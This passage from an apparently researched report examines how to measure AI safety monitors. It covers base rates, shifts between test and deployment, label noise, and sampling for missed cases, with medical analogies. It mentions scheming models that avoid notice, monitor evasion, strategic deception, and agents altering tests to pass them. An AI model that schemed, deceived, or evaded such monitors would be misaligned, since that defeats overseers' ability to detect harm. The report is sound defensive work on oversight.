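OpenAI's monitor raised no alert of the highest severity on real conversations. Assuming 10 million runs, a cautious reading of "tens of millions", this would rule out a rate above 0.3 per million if the monitor caught every such case, and above 1.5 per million if it caught 20%. The catch rate is hard to know. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had separately reported, but employees report only what they notice. A scheming model would try to avoid notice, and if the monitor's catch rate for scheming is near zero, the absence of alerts is very weak evidence that scheming is rare.

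Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the transcripts the detector did not flag, but the sample must be very large when harm is very rare. Anthropic's first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people read 10,000 of those and found no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would be 0.03%, or about 140,000 transcripts. Anthropic had a better reason for confidence, because its models needed internet access to break into outside systems, and the scan looked for signs of that access.

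The limit also holds only for the kind of work in the sample. If the 0.0% for monitor evasion at Transluce means no cases at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.08% of sessions. The rate in SWE-chat was more than 20 times that limit. If a company measured its base rate on its own engineers' sessions and then sold the same agent to the public, its estimate could be wrong by at least as much.

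## Whether error rates measured in tests hold in deployment

A developer who knows the base rate exactly can still miscalculate a monitor's precision, because the formula also uses TPR and FPR. The developer takes these from a test set and assumes they will be the same in deployment. This assumption is explicit in Precision@π, but test-set rankings by J or AUROC also depend on it to hold in deployment.

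### The fixed-mix assumption

Each class contains many kinds of item. Harmless requests to a chatbot include recipes, ordinary programming and security homework, and a detector for cyberattacks will probably flag the homework more often than the recipes. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind among harmless items, then

FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

TPR is the same sort of average over the kinds of harmful item. Neither average includes the base rate, so TPR and FPR stay the same when it changes, provided that the mix of kinds within each class and the detector's error rate on each kind also stay the same. In terms of probabilities, P(item | harmful) and P(item | harmless) are fixed and only P(harmful) changes.

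The mix of items often differs between test and deployment, because test builders choose both the kinds of item and the share that are harmful. For short prompts in the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, which monitor raised fewer false alarms depended on the kind of harmless prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic and 14% of hard negatives, while the selected probe flagged 0.7% and 6.7%. Both caught 91.4% of attacks. The precisions below assume a base rate of 0.1%.

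| Hard negatives among harmless prompts | FPR of Flash | FPR of the probe | Precision of Flash | Precision of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 0.44% | 0.76% | 17% | 11% |
| none | 0.3% | 0.7% | 23% | 12% |

A developer who tested Flash on a set with 50% hard negatives and then used it on traffic with 1% would underestimate its precision by a factor of almost 14, even with the right base rate. The order of the two detectors also reverses. Since they have the same TPR, every score ranks the one with the lower FPR higher, and that is the probe only if hard negatives make up more than about 5% of harmless prompts. So even J, which never changes its ranking with the base rate, can change it with the mix. (The gap between 0.3% and 0.7% may come from only a few false alarms, so the exact crossover is uncertain.)

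The mix of harmful items can matter even more. The simplest linear probe in the study missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed among whole code repositories. A test with only short attacks would give it a TPR of 86%, but its TPR in deployment would be 44% if half of the real attacks were placed among repositories.

A developer can set the threshold on live traffic instead of assuming that the FPR measured in tests will hold in deployment. TPR has no equally easy solution, because nobody has a large supply of labelled harmful items from deployment. Publishing error rates for each kind of item at least lets other developers recalculate the averages for their own mix of items.

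### Sensitivity and specificity in medicine

To test whether the error rates of medical tests vary with the base rate of disease, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 diagnostic studies from 552 meta-analyses in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. At high prevalence, the odds that a sick patient tested positive were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that a healthy patient tested negative were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% at low prevalence would therefore have about 85% and 90% at high prevalence, so its false-positive rate would double.

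The paper also cites a smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses. It too found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Some changes in earlier research reached 40 percentage points.

Sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence without prevalence being the cause. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how a change in the mix of patients can produce this pattern. Doctors diagnose many diseases when a continuous measurement, such as blood sugar, is above a cut-off. Since every measurement has some error, tests mostly misclassify people close to the cut-off. If the whole population becomes healthier, fewer people have the disease, and a larger share of those who do are borderline cases, so sensitivity falls. A smaller share of healthy people are close to the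 cut-off, so specificity rises.

Their simulations also show that prevalence alone doesn't determine the error rates. With 20% of people ill, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% in a population with many borderline cases, but 98% and 99% in one where the sick and the healthy were further apart.

In an invented example from the same article, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so a doctor who expects a prevalence of 10% calculates a precision of 78%. But a study in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which gives a precision of 50% at the same prevalence. A benchmark that contrasts obvious sabotage with routine programming resembles the first study, and will probably make a monitor look better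 than it is. A benchmark full of hard negatives may make it look worse, as in the Gemini example.

Developers can't use the medical figures to correct their own error rates. Murad and colleagues left out studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, whereas most AI benchmarks collect positive and negative examples separately. The typical prevalence was also above 10% in most of the meta-analyses, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues down to 0.1%.

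People's error rates can change even when the cases are the same. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, but the difference was not statistically significant.

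The radiologists knew the session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference. But a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found a similar effect. People searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the trials, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

An automated monitor that judges each item separately has no information about how rare harm is, so that rarity should not affect its judgments. It might affect the judgments of the people who review the monitor's alarms or label its golden set.

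### Doubtful labels for deception

Error rates are also hard to interpret if nobody is sure which test items are positive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be doing so by reflex. To distinguish a reflex from planned deception, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

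Role-play creates another difficulty. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, where there has been an incident only the agent knows about. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the researchers suspect that the model was writing fiction.

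They tested this suspicion by asking several Google models whether such prompts would be expected in deployment. All but one rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often answered that it was an AI researcher. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until asked.

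A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But it nearly always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini does believe it is Qwen, its claim is false but honest. A researcher who compares that claim with Gemini's usual answer would still label it a lie.

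Labels that count role-play as deception can make a TPR misleading. Suppose half of the "deceptive" examples in a test are role-play and half are strategic deception, and a probe catches 95% of the role-play but only 20% of the strategic deception. Its measured TPR would be 57.5%, but it would catch only 20% of strategic deception, the kind that matters in deployment. Researchers could solve this by reporting a separate error rate for each kind, if they could tell them apart.

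Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions. They would still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works for models that write down their plans, but it labels any unwritten deception as honest.
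- They could train a known belief into a model and then have it lie. Checking that the training worked raises the same questions about belief.
- They could study deception as it occurs in realistic work, where an agent's actions give better evidence of its beliefs. But realistic work also offers more innocent explanations for what the agent did.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on strategic deception. That may turn out to be true, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

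They also suggest choosing a target that researchers can observe in current models. For example, it is easier to establish whether an agent altered a test to pass it than whether it meant to deceive anyone. But a good score on this target is weak evidence about strategic deception.

### Label errors when harm is rare

Even with a clear definition, some labels will be wrong, and these mistakes distort measured error rates most when harm is rare. Suppose a golden set has 100,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the harmless items as harmful. That adds 999 false labels to the 100 true ones. A detector with a true TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful items and about one of the mislabelled ones, so its measured TPR is 91 out of 1,099, or about 8%.

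If the detector and the labeller make their mistakes independently, and s is the share of harmful labels that are correct, then

apparent TPR = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

The next table keeps the same detector and the same 1% labelling error, and changes only the base rate of the golden set.

| Base rate of the golden set | Harmful labels that are correct | Apparent TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 89% |
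| 10% | 92% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 8% |

The apparent FPR stays at 0.1% throughout, so the apparent J falls with the apparent recall, from 0.89 to 0.08. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) makes the general point that J, recall and specificity are independent of the base rate only if the labels are perfect.

Precision hardly changes in this example, because the labeller misjudges only 1% of the false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector's true precision is 47.4% and its apparent precision is 47.9%.

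Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the problem for language models that label radiology reports. At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect detector appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53% when the labels had a specificity of 90%. (Their abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but by the formula above that would produce 69%.)

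Errors that the detector shares with the labeller have the opposite effect. Suppose another detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and its false alarms are exactly the 999 items that the labeller got wrong. It would appear to catch 99% of harmful items and raise no false alarms, although only 8% of its alarms would be real. This is an extreme case, but some overlap is likely if the labeller and the detector are similar language models. Hard cases can also mislead both. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, most of the items that the language model wrongly labels as violations are borderline under the policy, and few are plainly harmless.

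*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that recover a test's true error rates from those of the labels. But at low base rates, the labels' error rates must be known extremely accurately. In the set of 100,000 items, a developer who knows that the labels have a specificity of 99% will correctly calculate that there are 100 harmful items. If the developer instead estimates the specificity at 99.1%, the result will be about 200, and at 98.9% it will be slightly below zero.

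Having people check every item labelled harmful is usually better. In this example they would check 1,099 items instead of 100,000, and removing the false labels would restore the measured TPR to 90%. Harmful items that the labeller missed would stay mislabelled, but they affect the measured rates less. If the labeller misses 10% of the harmful items at random, the measured TPR stays about the same and the measured FPR rises by 0.009 percentage points.

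### Measuring errors in production

Reviewers can measure some error rates directly in deployment, without making assumptions about the mix of cases. Precision is the easiest to measure, because they only have to read a random sample of alarms. If 150 of 400 sampled alarms are real, the estimated precision is 37.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points.

Recall is much harder to measure because the misses are among the items that nobody flagged. In the earlier example of a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, Monitor B leaves 400 harmful actions among 998,401 unflagged ones, so reviewers would read about 2,500 for each miss they found. The next table assumes that the reviewers have already checked every alarm and know that 600 were real.

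| Unflagged actions reviewed | Misses they would expect to find | 95% range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 17% to 100% (if they find none) |
| 10,000 | 4 | 37% to 85% |
| 100,000 | 40 | 52% to 68% |

At the $2 per check assumed earlier, the largest sample would cost $200,000. The ranges also assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they overlooked harmful actions at the radiologists' rate of 30%, they would find 28 of the 40 misses and estimate the catch rate at 68% instead of 60%. If they wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless actions as harmful, they would count about 140 misses and estimate the catch rate at 30%. Checking everything they marked as harmful a second time would remove most of that error at little cost.

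Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the items that look suspicious. Dobi and colleagues sample content with a probability that rises with its views and risk score, and a small constant in the formula gives every item some chance of selection. They weight each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the risk scores are poor. They also measure the labeller's error rates on samples drawn in the same way, because a convenience sample may have a different mix of content.

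For Monitor B, suppose a second detector puts 80% of the misses among the most suspicious 1% of unflagged actions, and the team reads 5,000 actions from that group and 5,000 from the rest. It would expect to find about 160 misses in the suspicious group, compared with four in a simple random sample of 10,000. But each harmful action found in the other group would represent about 200 in the full stream, so the estimate still depends heavily on whether the team finds one there. A new kind of harm that neither detector recognised would also be in that group.

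Planting known cases, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, takes less work. They suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine checks. A developer could insert 100 harmful actions into a monitor's normal stream and estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. If the planted cases also go to the human reviewers, the developer can measure how many get past both the monitor and the reviewers. But the measured catch rate depends on which cases the developer plants. If they are all crude attacks and the real ones are subtle, the measured rate will be too high, however many cases the developer plants.
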